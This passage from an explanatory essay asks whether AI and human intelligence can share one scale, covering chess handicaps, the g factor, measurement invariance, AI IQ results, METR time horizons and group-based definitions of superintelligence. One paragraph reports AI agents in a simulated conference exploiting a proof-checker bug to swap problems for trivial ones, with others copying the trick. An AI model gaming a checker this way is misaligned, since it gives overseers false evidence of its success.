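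Piece handicaps also don't form equal steps. Chess books usually count a knight as 3 pawns, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. From its handicap games, the Leela Chess Zero project puts a missing knight at about 3 pawns, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. It also estimates that with 90 minutes per player, Leela would be an even match for someone rated 2,600 when it lacks a knight and 2,400 when it lacks a rook. One pawn would then be worth 200 rating points, and applying that rate to a game without a handicap would give Leela a rating of 3,200. VnExpress puts it above 3,600. The project's estimates are rough and Leela was playing quickly, so the disagreement doesn't establish which rating is wrong, but it leaves the size of the gap between Leela and human players uncertain.

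Handicap games also reward a special skill. The versions of Leela built for them avoid trading pieces and keep the position complicated until the human makes a mistake. A program equally good at ordinary chess but without this adaptation might have to give a much smaller handicap to make the match even. The Go expert who gave KataGo nine stones is a more extreme example, because the handicap alone would make the expert seem far stronger than a superhuman program.

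### A player who doubts there are higher levels

The short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (Yudkowsky, 2025) uses chess to argue that minds far above ours are possible. Mr. Humman, a club player in a small American town, believes he belongs to the "top tier" of chess. He thinks players who have learned all the key ideas have different strengths, and that none of them is truly better than another.

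When an International Master named Mr. Assi visits the town, Humman gives himself a 40 percent chance of beating him. Tessa, a younger resident, points out that International Masters have ratings of at least 2,400, so Humman would need a rating of about 2,330 to have that chance. Assi beats him easily while playing two other games and editing an essay. Humman admits that Assi is faster but not that his moves are better. He offers to become Assi's partner and make up for his weaknesses.

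Humman objects that no single number can describe a player. Tessa answers that a rating doesn't have to correspond to a single number in a player's head. It is useful as long as player A usually beats player C whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C. Two players can differ in many small skills, with most of the differences favouring the same player.

The conversation then turns to AI. Humman argues that language and abstract thought have already put humans in the top tier of intelligence. Tessa replies that arguments like his would also prove that humans are no smarter than squirrels. The story ends when tiny flying robots kill them both.

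The story makes a good case that failing to see a higher level is weak evidence that there isn't one. Humman doesn't realise he is losing until near the end of the game, and KataGo made the same mistake against a much weaker player. But Assi's superiority is easy to check because chess has agreed rules and results, and no single contest can settle who is more intelligent. Humman's views are also easy to refute. One reader commented that informed people who disagree with Yudkowsky mostly argue about other things, such as how quickly AI will improve.

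Another reader objected that Tessa assumes some moves are simply better than others, when a move might work against one style of play and fail against another. The reader added that such cycles seem to matter less near the top of real games. The Go results suggest caution about that, at least for programs that play far better than people but not perfectly.

### Ratings at perfect play

Chess has a highest possible level of play, far above the human range. The game is finite, so from any position either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw. A perfect player never makes a move that worsens this result. Nobody has solved chess, but the many draws between engines suggest that perfect play from the usual starting position leads to a draw.

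If so, ratings have to level off. Suppose an engine never loses with White, even to a perfect opponent. It plays White in half its games and gets at least half a point in each of them, so it scores at least 25 percent overall, and the perfect player can't lead it by more than 191 rating points. If the engine never loses with Black either, the lead is zero.

A perfect player might not have a high rating. A reader of Yudkowsky's story imagined a program that offers a draw whenever perfect play would lead to one, and otherwise avoids positions in which its opponent could easily go wrong. It would draw with beginners, so its rating might stay below 1,000. Another program could play just as perfectly in the mathematical sense but choose the moves that people find hardest to answer. It would beat them every time, so its rating would be far higher.

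Some people conclude that intelligence can keep rising after a chess rating has stopped. They are right in one respect, because the game itself limits the rating. A bright child can draw every game of noughts and crosses against a superintelligence, so we can't use those results to compare their intelligence. Science and engineering have no known equivalent of perfect chess, and solving one problem often leads to harder ones.

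But this doesn't prove that intelligence has no limit. Many tasks have a best possible result, and missing information can limit even a perfect reasoner, as in weather forecasting. Game ratings can't show whether the world will always contain harder problems on which a better mind would do better.

Chess shows that progress can continue after a rating becomes uninformative. The best engines mostly draw with each other in ordinary games, but Leela Chess Zero has learned to beat grandmasters from handicap positions that people once considered hopeless. In late 2025 the Leela team expected its handicap versions to keep improving much faster than is possible in standard chess, where there is little room left to improve.

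## Can humans and machines be placed on one line at all?

A chess rating can cover both people and programs because they play the same game by the same rules. Intelligence involves thousands of different tasks, and one number can describe it well only if those who do well on some tasks also tend to do well on the others. This is true among people to a surprising extent, but we can't infer from evidence about people whether it also holds across people and machines.

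### The general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Mental tests show the same pattern. People with large vocabularies are, on average, also better at arithmetic, at remembering digits and at completing visual patterns. Spearman's explanation was a general factor, g, that contributes to every test alongside abilities specific to each one. In the simplest version of his model,

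score on a test = λ × g + specific part,

where scores and g all have an average of 0 and an SD of 1. The number λ, called the loading, is the test's correlation with g. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. If vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 and arithmetic 0.7, the two should correlate 0.56.

The strength of these correlations determines how well one number can summarise a person's results. If every pair of ten tests has the same correlation r, the best single summary accounts for (1 + 9r)/10 of the variation in scores. When r is 0, that is 10 percent, no more than one test's share. When r is 0.4, it is 46 percent, and real sets of tests often fall between 40 and 50 percent. A single number therefore leaves out about half of the differences between people's results but is still useful.

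Because g describes differences among people, abilities that nearly everyone shares hardly affect it. Testers usually leave out tasks such as crossing a crowded room, recognising a friend or following a conversation, because nearly all healthy adults can do them. A machine could fail at all of these tasks and still score very well on the tests.

Even if people and machines each have a strong general factor, the two groups may not fit on one line. Suppose three people score 1, 2 and 3 on both a vocabulary test and a spatial test, while three machines score 4, 5 and 6 on vocabulary and 1, 2 and 3 on the spatial test. One number perfectly describes the differences within each group. But the weakest machine beats the best person on vocabulary, 4 to 3, and loses on the spatial test, 1 to 3, so neither group's number shows which of the two is ahead overall.

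Language models seem to have something like a general factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports that their abilities are related, and the Epoch Capabilities Index describes their benchmark scores fairly well with one number. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) points out that these correlations might only reflect model size and the amount of training data, since a larger model trained on more text tends to do better on most benchmarks. The main way models differ from each other could therefore be different from the main way people differ.

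### Is "smarter than humans" meaningless?

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects a single line. He calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He says people picture intelligence as loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius at the loud end and a superintelligence louder still. He prefers to compare minds with symphonies, which differ in pitch, melody and instruments as well as loudness.

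Kelly knows of no scientific evidence that animals as different as a gorilla, an octopus and a parrot can be ranked by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but is much worse than people at other things. Kelly expects AI to bring many new kinds of mind that are "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

He also predicts that no single system will outperform people at everything they do. Engineers have to make trade-offs, so a general machine can't outperform specialised ones. Industrial machines as a group can outrun, outlift and outcut people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

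This prediction weakens his claim about meaning. If we can understand the idea of one system doing everything better than people, then "smarter than humans" has at least one clear meaning. The argument from trade-offs is also insufficient, because a general AI might lose to the best specialised chess program and still beat every human at chess.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and general intelligence as the capacity to do so across a broad range of goals and environments. They argue that measuring general intelligence with one number would require listing the types of task, weighting them, measuring performance on each and combining the results. One such model might give a system a score of 3.56, but there would always be another, about as plausible,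 that gave a very different score.

The choice of tasks also tends to favour people. Humans can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. They don't think one absurd error, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle, shows that a system lacks general intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't show that people lack it.

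Without a correct set of weights, there is no unique score, but some comparisons are still possible. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They also expect people to keep some advantages for as long as our architecture differs from that of AI. This difference in architecture is a good reason to expect AI's abilities to be uneven, but a weaker reason to expect its weakest abilities to stay below ours, because all of a system's abilities can rise above the human level while remaining uneven.

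### Higher levels without a single scale

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that intelligence is not a simple scalar quantity (*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). They accept that more computing hardware may not always make an AI smarter, that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, and that progress can stall. But they see no reason for it to stall near the human level. They add that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet there is still a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees.

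Chimpanzees may not be worse than humans at everything. In a Japanese experiment published in 2007, a young chimpanzee remembered the positions of briefly flashed numerals better than university students did, although people later matched it with practice. Hardly anyone would give this skill enough weight to rank chimpanzees above humans overall, so Yudkowsky and Soares can speak of a higher level without claiming that humans win at every task. Their comparison of humans with chimpanzees shows that such a gap between minds is possible, but not that there will be one between AI and humans.

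Another approach is to compare people and machines on one ability at a time. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that an AI can be radically non-human and still be comparable with people in reasoning, planning or learning. Each comparison requires a test that measures the same ability in both.

### Measurement invariance

Sühr and colleagues argue that an IQ test or a personality questionnaire may give a machine a score that doesn't mean what it means for a person. They compare this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot was dead.

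Psychologists check for this problem by testing for measurement invariance, which means that a test works the same way in different groups. If X is a test result, ξ is the ability behind it and F gives the chance of each possible result, the condition is

F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ).

Humans and machines can be placed on one scale only if each question is equally hard for humans and machines of equal ability. Once we know a test-taker's ability, also knowing whether it is a human or a machine should not help us predict its result.

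Suppose a question has a Rasch difficulty of 0 for people and 2 for machines. A person with an ability of 1 would answer it correctly 73 percent of the time, while a machine with the same ability would do so 27 percent of the time. A tester who assumed that the difficulty was the same for both would wrongly conclude that the machine was two units less able than the person.

Sühr and colleagues compared humans and GPT-4 on a personality questionnaire. One item asks whether the test-taker is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. The trait of open-mindedness explained 36 percent of the variation in answers among 470 people, but only 6 percent across 100 runs of GPT-4. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) had already concluded that either language models lack human personality or the tests measure something else in them. However, evidence about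 personality doesn't settle the question for ability, and repeated runs of one model may not vary the way different people do.

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. They gave six chatbots, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, two tests that students had also taken. One had 22 chemistry questions, and the other was the 40-question mathematical part of a university entrance exam. Each chatbot took each test 20 times. For each question, the researchers compared students and chatbots with similar scores on the rest of the test.

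Chatbots and equally able students performed very differently on 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance-exam questions, with each group doing better on some. One of the chemistry results was unreliable, because the method also often flagged that question when it compared two human groups. On the other nine chemistry questions, the chatbots did better on four and worse on five.

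| Chemistry questions | Students, average correct | Chatbots, average correct |
|---|---|---|
| The four that favoured chatbots | 46% | 89% |
| The five that favoured students | 83% | 44% |
| All 22 | 71% | 76% |

The chatbots would be far ahead on a test of only the first four questions, and the students would be far ahead on a test of only the other five. Two chemistry experts thought the chatbots were good at applying formal rules, such as assigning oxidation states. The chatbots did worse on questions that depended on diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations. They may also have seen some of the questions in training, and 120 runs of six systems vary much less than 120 students.

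This method can find only relative differences in difficulty. If every question were two units harder for machines, the machines would look two units less able, because researchers judge ability from the other questions. A test can therefore pass a check for invariance and still be unfair to one group as a whole.

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether questions that are harder for people are also harder for language models. They used the answers of 21 models to estimate Rasch difficulties for questions from four exams, then compared these with difficulties based on human answers. The correlation ranged from 0.13 for American medical licensing questions to 0.39 for mathematics questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Of the third of medical questions that were hardest for people, 70 percent were each solved by more than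 90 percent of the models.

The low correlation for medicine is partly a ceiling effect. For 76 percent of the medical questions, more than 90 percent of the models answered correctly, so the answers show little about which questions were harder. The mismatch also came mostly from questions that were hard for people but easy for models. Of the questions that were easiest for people, the share that most models failed was zero in medicine and only 1.3 percent in SAT mathematics.

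Invariance can fail even between two versions of the same test. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared how hard questions are for language models in English and in other languages. Difficulty changed significantly for 48 percent of the questions in a school mathematics benchmark and 32 percent of those in MMLU, the test of general knowledge. The average shift on MMLU was 1.5 units, enough to change the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 4.5. If translating a question can change its difficulty this much for machines, we can't assume that the question is equally hard for machines and people.

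### What AI systems score on IQ tests

The website Tracking AI regularly gives AI systems a public IQ test from Mensa Norway. According to Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026), a Croatian news report, the test consists of 35 visual puzzles. Some models receive the pictures and others descriptions in words. If a model refuses to answer, Tracking AI can ask the same question up to ten times.

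Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?*, a Turkish report, lists the scores from April 2026. For several models it gives both versions:

| Model | IQ with pictures | IQ with descriptions in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 145 | 73 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 139 | 133 |
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 133 | 145 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 132 | 141 |
| GPT 5.3 | 109 | 136 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 82 | 130 |

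GPT 5.4 Pro tied for the highest score on the list, 145, when the test used pictures, and had the lowest, 73, when it used verbal descriptions. On human norms, 145 is in the top 0.2 percent and 73 is in the bottom 4 percent. The lower score may reflect a problem with how the model handled the descriptions, but a tester who saw only that score would have badly misjudged it.

Public puzzles and their answers may also appear in a model's training data, so Tracking AI has a second, unpublished test. OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the unpublished one in April 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scored 136 and Claude Fable 5 130 on the unpublished test, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). Exposure in training can't explain every gap between the two tests, since Money.bg's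 *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) lists one model with 130 on the unpublished test and 73 on the public one.

These scores show that the best models solve such puzzles better than most people. ETtoday and Bug both warn that the scores don't measure how accurate a model's facts are, how well it uses tools or how it performs in real work. A machine's abilities need not be correlated as people's are, so researchers have to test each one separately.

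A test that places humans and machines on one scale may have to ask the same question more than once. A person who can answer a simple question can usually answer it again after a slight rewording, so most tests for humans ask only once. In November 2026, Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam, which checks whether AI models answer simple questions consistently across repeated attempts and small changes, according to *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026).

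### One number at the top of the human range

A single number also works less well for exceptionally able people. Suppose a test correlates 0.8 with the ability it is meant to measure, and both are normally distributed. People who score z SDs above average on the test will average only 0.8z SDs above average in ability, and their abilities will vary with an SD of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6.

A score of 160 on this test is 4 SDs above the average. People with that score have an average ability 3.2 SDs above the average, equivalent to an IQ of 148, and about 95 percent of them have an ability between 130 and 166. The gap between score and average ability is 3 points at a score of 115 and 12 points at 160. If the same rule held at 300, the gap would be 40 points.

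The highest scorer is therefore often not the ablest person. Among a million people, we would expect the top score to be about 173, but the person who gets it would have an expected ability equivalent to 158, and about 50 people in the million would be above that level. Retaking the test wouldn't solve the problem if the score partly reflects a lasting advantage that has little to do with intelligence, such as familiarity with this kind of puzzle.

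AI developers face a similar problem when they select the best of many trial models by benchmark score, because part of the winner's lead may come from something specific to the benchmark. But we can't correct an AI's IQ score by multiplying its distance from the average by 0.8, because 0.8 is a correlation that describes differences among people.

Spearman also suspected that g matters less among more able people. In 1989, Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel sorted Wechsler test-takers into groups by ability. The subtests correlated about twice as strongly in the least able group as in the most able. If the average correlation between ten tests falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the share of the variation that one number can explain falls from 64 to 37 percent.

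One possible reason that subtest scores correlate less among able people is that a problem affecting the whole brain lowers every score, while able people differ more in what they are good at. Not every study finds this effect, and a test's ceiling can produce the same pattern. If most able people get nearly full marks on a subtest, the remaining differences are largely due to luck, which weakens its correlation with other subtests. If the effect is real, however, a single line describes people least well at the top, which is the end we would have to extend to reach a superintelligence.

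### Better at every task

We can still compare some minds without reducing them to one number. If a system does at least as well as a person on every task and better on at least one, it ranks above that person. The same rule can rank the person above the system. If they do equally well on every task, they tie, and if each is better at some task, we leave them unranked. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order.

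Here are some invented scores on three tasks. The first row gives the best human result on each task, and these may come from three different people. The last column weights reading diagrams at 80 percent and the other two tasks at 10 percent each.

| | Mathematics | Programming | Reading diagrams | Average with equal weights | Average with diagrams at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human on each task | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8.3 | 8.8 |
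| System A | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| System B | 20 | 15 | 4 | 13.0 | 6.7 |

System A ranks above every human with any positive weights, because it scores higher than they do on every component. System B ranks first with equal weights but last when diagrams get 80 percent of the weight. Rescaling the scores in any way that preserves their order would leave System A above the humans, but it could change System B's rank.

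Most pairs of people would be unranked too. If ten abilities were unrelated, the chance that one of two people was better at all ten would be 1 in 512. The correlations behind g raise that chance, but in many pairs, each person is still better at some abilities.

A system with a large enough average lead can be better than the best human at every task, even if its abilities are very uneven. Suppose its leads over the best human on 100 tasks follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. With an average lead of 1, the system would be behind on about 16 tasks. With an average lead of 3, it would have an 87 percent chance of being ahead on all 100, if the leads were independent. But if the standard deviation were 3, even an average lead of 5 would leave it behind on about five tasks.

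Much of the disagreement about whether AI will surpass people at everything therefore depends on whether its average lead grows faster than its unevenness. Most models failed hardly any of the exam questions from Li and colleagues that people found easy, which suggests that people have few advantages left on that kind of test. The chemistry questions and picture puzzles show larger weaknesses, at least in the models tested.

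The answer also depends on how finely we divide the tasks. In the study by Zeinfeld and colleagues, chatbots outscored humans on the chemistry test as a whole but did worse on 8 of its 22 questions. A Go program can be superhuman in ordinary games and still lose to a particular trick. If every question or position counted as a separate task, hardly any system would be better than humans at all of them.

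Bostrom's definition of superintelligence avoids this by requiring superiority in "virtually all" domains of interest. Someone then has to decide which exceptions are unimportant, which amounts to giving them little weight. But people don't have to agree on exact weights. If mathematics and programming have equal weight, System B has a higher average than the humans whenever diagrams get less than about 66 percent of the weight. Two people who give diagrams 10 percent and 50 percent would disagree about System B's score but agree that it is ahead.

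## What could measure superhuman ability without ranking people?

Even if an AI were better than every person at every task, we would still want to know by how much. Researchers have proposed measuring its ability by how few people can solve the same problems, how many hours of human work a task takes, or how large a group of experts the AI can outperform. Others have tried to measure it without reference to people. Each proposal needs what seismologists had when they replaced Richter's scale: a clear unit, evidence that the unit works within the familiar range (here, the human range), and some reason to trust it above that range.

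### Difficulty as rarity

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, define a question's difficulty by how few people can answer it. Its level is

L = −log_B(p),

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly and B is the base of the logarithm. With a base of 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0, one that a tenth of people can answer is at level 1, and one that a thousandth can answer is at level 3. Testers can then give an AI the level of the questions it gets right about half the time.

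The levels build on ADeLe, a set of 18 scales for what a question requires, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of natural science. A language model rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on each scale, following written descriptions of the levels. ADeLe's designers assumed that each extra level divides the number of people who succeed by about ten. Romero and colleagues checked this against human test results.

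The text-only questions came from five sources. PISA and TIMSS are international school tests, the first for 15-year-olds and the second for pupils aged about 9 to 14. ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests, supplied 25 questions. One ICAR sample included nearly 97,000 people, whose average age was 26 and about three quarters of whom lived in the United States. The UK Biobank, a health study of middle-aged and older adults, supplied 13 questions that 168,415 people had answered. The last source was a set of 401 questions answered by 189 British and American residents.

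None of these groups resembles the world's population, so Romero and colleagues asked five language models to adjust the results. In one prompt, 19 percent of PISA students had worked out a man's walking speed from a formula, and the model had to estimate what percentage of all people alive in 2025 could do the same, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and other factors. An answer of 10 percent would put the question at level 1.

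To test the method, the researchers gave the models the success rate of one subgroup, such as the younger test takers, and asked for the rate in the whole sample, which the researchers already knew. The estimates were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR and 12 to 16 on TIMSS. Assuming that the whole sample did as well as the subgroup gives errors of about 7 and 13 points, so the models helped on ICAR but hardly at all on TIMSS. In one cluster of countries, which included Singapore, Finland and Egypt, the models' TIMSS estimates were almost unrelated to the real results.

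Nobody has measured how the whole world would do on these questions, so the final step, estimating humanity's results from the test takers', remains unchecked. The models' estimates also disagreed. On ICAR, DeepSeek's estimates for the world differed from the test takers' results by 17 percentage points on average, and Grok's by 34. The test takers were unusually young and educated, so some difference is likely, but the two models can't both be right.

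Small errors in estimating the share of people who can answer a question also matter far more for hard questions. If half the world can answer a question, an error of 3 percentage points changes its level by only about 0.03. If one person in a thousand can answer it, overestimating the share by 3 points lowers its level from 3 to 1.5.

Romero and colleagues then fitted a separate base for each kind of demand. The bases ranged from 1.26 to 31.95, so level 5 means very different things on different scales:

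| Demand | Fitted base | People who would succeed at level 5 | Level of a question that only one living person could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.9 |
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 31.95 | 1 in 33 million | 6.6 |
| Attention | 17.19 | 1 in 1.5 million | 8.0 |
| Knowledge | 5.08 | 1 in 3,400 | 14.0 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.74 | 1 in 16 | 41 |
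| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | 1 in 3 | 99 |

These bases are rough because each comes from a line through at most five averages, which rest on the language models' estimates. For social reasoning, the line sloped the wrong way, so questions with higher ratings seemed easier. The results are still good evidence against using a base of 10 for everything.

The last column shows the level that only one living person would reach. With a base of 10 and 8.2 billion people, that level is about 9.9. Level 12 would mean one person in a trillion, and there aren't a trillion people to test.

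Within the human range, the levels are percentiles in another form. With a base of 10, level 3 is the 99.9th percentile, or an IQ of 146. Romero and colleagues describe the levels as a ratio scale, and the number of people who succeed does have a true zero. But that number doesn't measure difficulty. About 6 million people speak Danish, so a simple, untranslated question in Danish would be at level 3.1, even though most Danish schoolchildren could answer it.

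### Problems that nobody had solved

If nobody has solved a problem, p is 0 and the formula gives no finite level. AI systems solved several such problems in 2026. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists some of the results. One is a proof that the equations for fluid flow, with an added outside force, can break down in finite time. Another is a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. AI systems also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard type of logic puzzle takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case.

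The level of such a problem also falls as people learn its solution. According to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the first one. Anyone who studies a proof can reproduce it, which lowers the problem's level without changing how hard the first proof was to find. If testers count only people who haven't seen a solution, p returns to 0.

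We could instead count how many years a problem stayed open or how many people had tried it. Both depend on how famous the problem was, and an obscure problem may stay open for decades because hardly anyone works on it. The cost of the AI's computing time is easier to measure, but a better system might solve the same problem for a thousandth of the cost, so that cost depends on the system as much as on the problem. The results show that AI systems have gone beyond what people had achieved on these problems, but not how far beyond.

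Mathematics suits this purpose well because a computer can check a proof that no person could have found. But the checking program has to be reliable. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and eventually staged a boycott. Most other fields lack even an imperfect checker for answers beyond human ability.

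### Hours of human work

Time is a more familiar unit than rarity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI system's 50 percent time horizon as how long a human expert takes to complete tasks at which the system should succeed half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR usually measures how long a task takes humans by paying skilled professionals to attempt it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that METR typically has about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two engineers succeed in 4 and 9 hours and two others fail, the task counts as √(4 × 9) = 6 hours long.

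METR then runs the AI six times on each task and fits a curve for its chance of success. The curve has the same shape as in item response theory, with difficulty measured by how long the task takes people. A horizon of 12 hours therefore refers to human working time, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

This scale has worked well for tracking progress within the human range. METR published an update in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months and a 40-year career in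 a little over three years. By then no single person could complete the longest tasks for comparison.

Measurement became difficult well before that point. METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks to 228, but only 31 of them took people 8 hours or more. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, so the set can measure longer horizons, though still only up to a limit.

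If no human can finish a task, there are no completion times to average. Failed attempts show only that the task takes longer than people spent on it, and perhaps no amount of time would be enough. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes a way to estimate human completion times from AI models' performance, which could produce an estimate even for such a task. But we can check these estimates only on tasks that people have finished.

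The horizon also depends on the required success rate. *BRIDGE* gives the best models of early 2026 a horizon of about 2 hours at 50 percent success and 40 minutes at 80 percent. If the usual curve holds, the horizon at 99 percent would be about 3 minutes.

Human experts fail too, particularly on long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* criticises measuring horizons at a fixed success rate for this reason. If engineers succeed at only 30 percent of 20-hour tasks and an AI succeeds at 40 percent, the AI is better than they are at that length, but its 50 percent horizon is below 20 hours. We could instead define the horizon as the task length at which the AI's success rate falls below the human rate. But an AI that beat people at every length would have no horizon, and if the two rates fell almost in parallel, a small change in the data could change the horizon enormously. In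 the discussion of a LessWrong post titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* (about 844,000 years), a commenter says that Claude 4.5's curve has basically caught up with the human slope.

How long a task takes people is also only a rough guide to how hard it is for AI. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among METR's tasks of similar length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, concludes that horizons depend on the human baseline and the kind of task.

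Time horizons can differ greatly between kinds of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. The 50 percent horizon for this work is therefore at most a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such gaps that the best-known charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Part of the gap between OpenAI's and METR's results may come from different ways of estimating times and judging success.

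METR's update also included tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A one-week horizon is hard to interpret for a system that fails at some much shorter tasks, except as a measure of one kind of work.

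### Paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark made of freelance projects that clients had paid for. An AI agent's score is the share of projects on which its result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

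These projects are closer to ordinary work than most benchmarks are, but the index has a ceiling at 100 percent. It also can't include a project that no professional could complete, because there would be no human result to compare with.

The price clients would pay for superhuman work has no such upper limit, but it depends on supply as well as quality. If a company ran a million copies of a system that could design better batteries than any person, the price of a design might fall to almost nothing without any change in the system's ability.

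The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another measure METR has tried, this one in dollars. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and human workers achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1 percent gain in speed. Starting from an already fast version, the six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

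An AI that was cheaper than people at every budget would have no expenditure horizon, because the two costs would never meet. But the contest also has a physical result, the training time, which people had cut from about 45 minutes to under two. If an AI cut it to one minute, we could measure the gain with a clock even if no person could match it. Like grams of oil in maize, minutes work as a unit above the human range because they don't depend on human performance, but training time covers only this one task.

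### Outperforming a group

Groups of people can do things that no individual can, so comparing an AI with groups raises the upper end of the human range. Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. As a minimum, they suggest it should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and be at least about ten times as fast.

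The experts may use only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Without a limit like this, they could build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem, so no AI could pass the test.

This bar is much higher than beating the best person. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years do 200,000 years of work, several thousand times what one person does in a career. The bar is also closer to what people usually fear or hope for from superintelligence, since large organisations build aircraft and develop vaccines that no individual could.

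Nobody could run the full comparison. At $150,000 a year per expert, one attempt at one problem would cost $30 billion, and testers would need attempts in every important field. They also couldn't find 20,000 experts who know nothing discovered since 2010. Some historical cases are partial substitutes, such as a disease that a whole research field has failed to cure. But the people in a field work on many different problems and often compete, so their failure doesn't show what a well-coordinated group could have done.

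Testers could measure an AI by the size of the human group it matches, starting with small groups. One version might do as well as 10 programmers on a project, and a later version as well as 100. However, the number of people isn't a steady unit, because extra people help more with some jobs than with others. A group of 20,000 can check a million chemical samples twice as fast as a group of 10,000. But on a job that depends on one brilliant idea, the ability of the best member may matter most. If ability follows a normal curve, doubling the group from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the expected ability of its best member only from about 3.85 to 4.0 standard deviations above the average.

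In chess, adding players to a group soon stops helping. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then ranked first in the world, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. Genewein and colleagues avoid part of this problem by letting the group rely on its best member if that works better than teamwork. But no number of grandmasters could reliably beat a modern engine. The engine's equivalent group size is therefore infinite, and two engines of very different strength would get the same result.

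Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that makes the comparison easier. A system would count as superintelligent if it performed almost identically with and without help from a large group of people. Testers could check this by letting experts help only one of two copies of the system on a real task. The researchers keep their main definition, and they think this one would often set a higher bar because people can achieve much more with an AI's help. The test also gives only a threshold, so it couldn't show which of two systems was better if human help made no difference to either.

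### Every possible task

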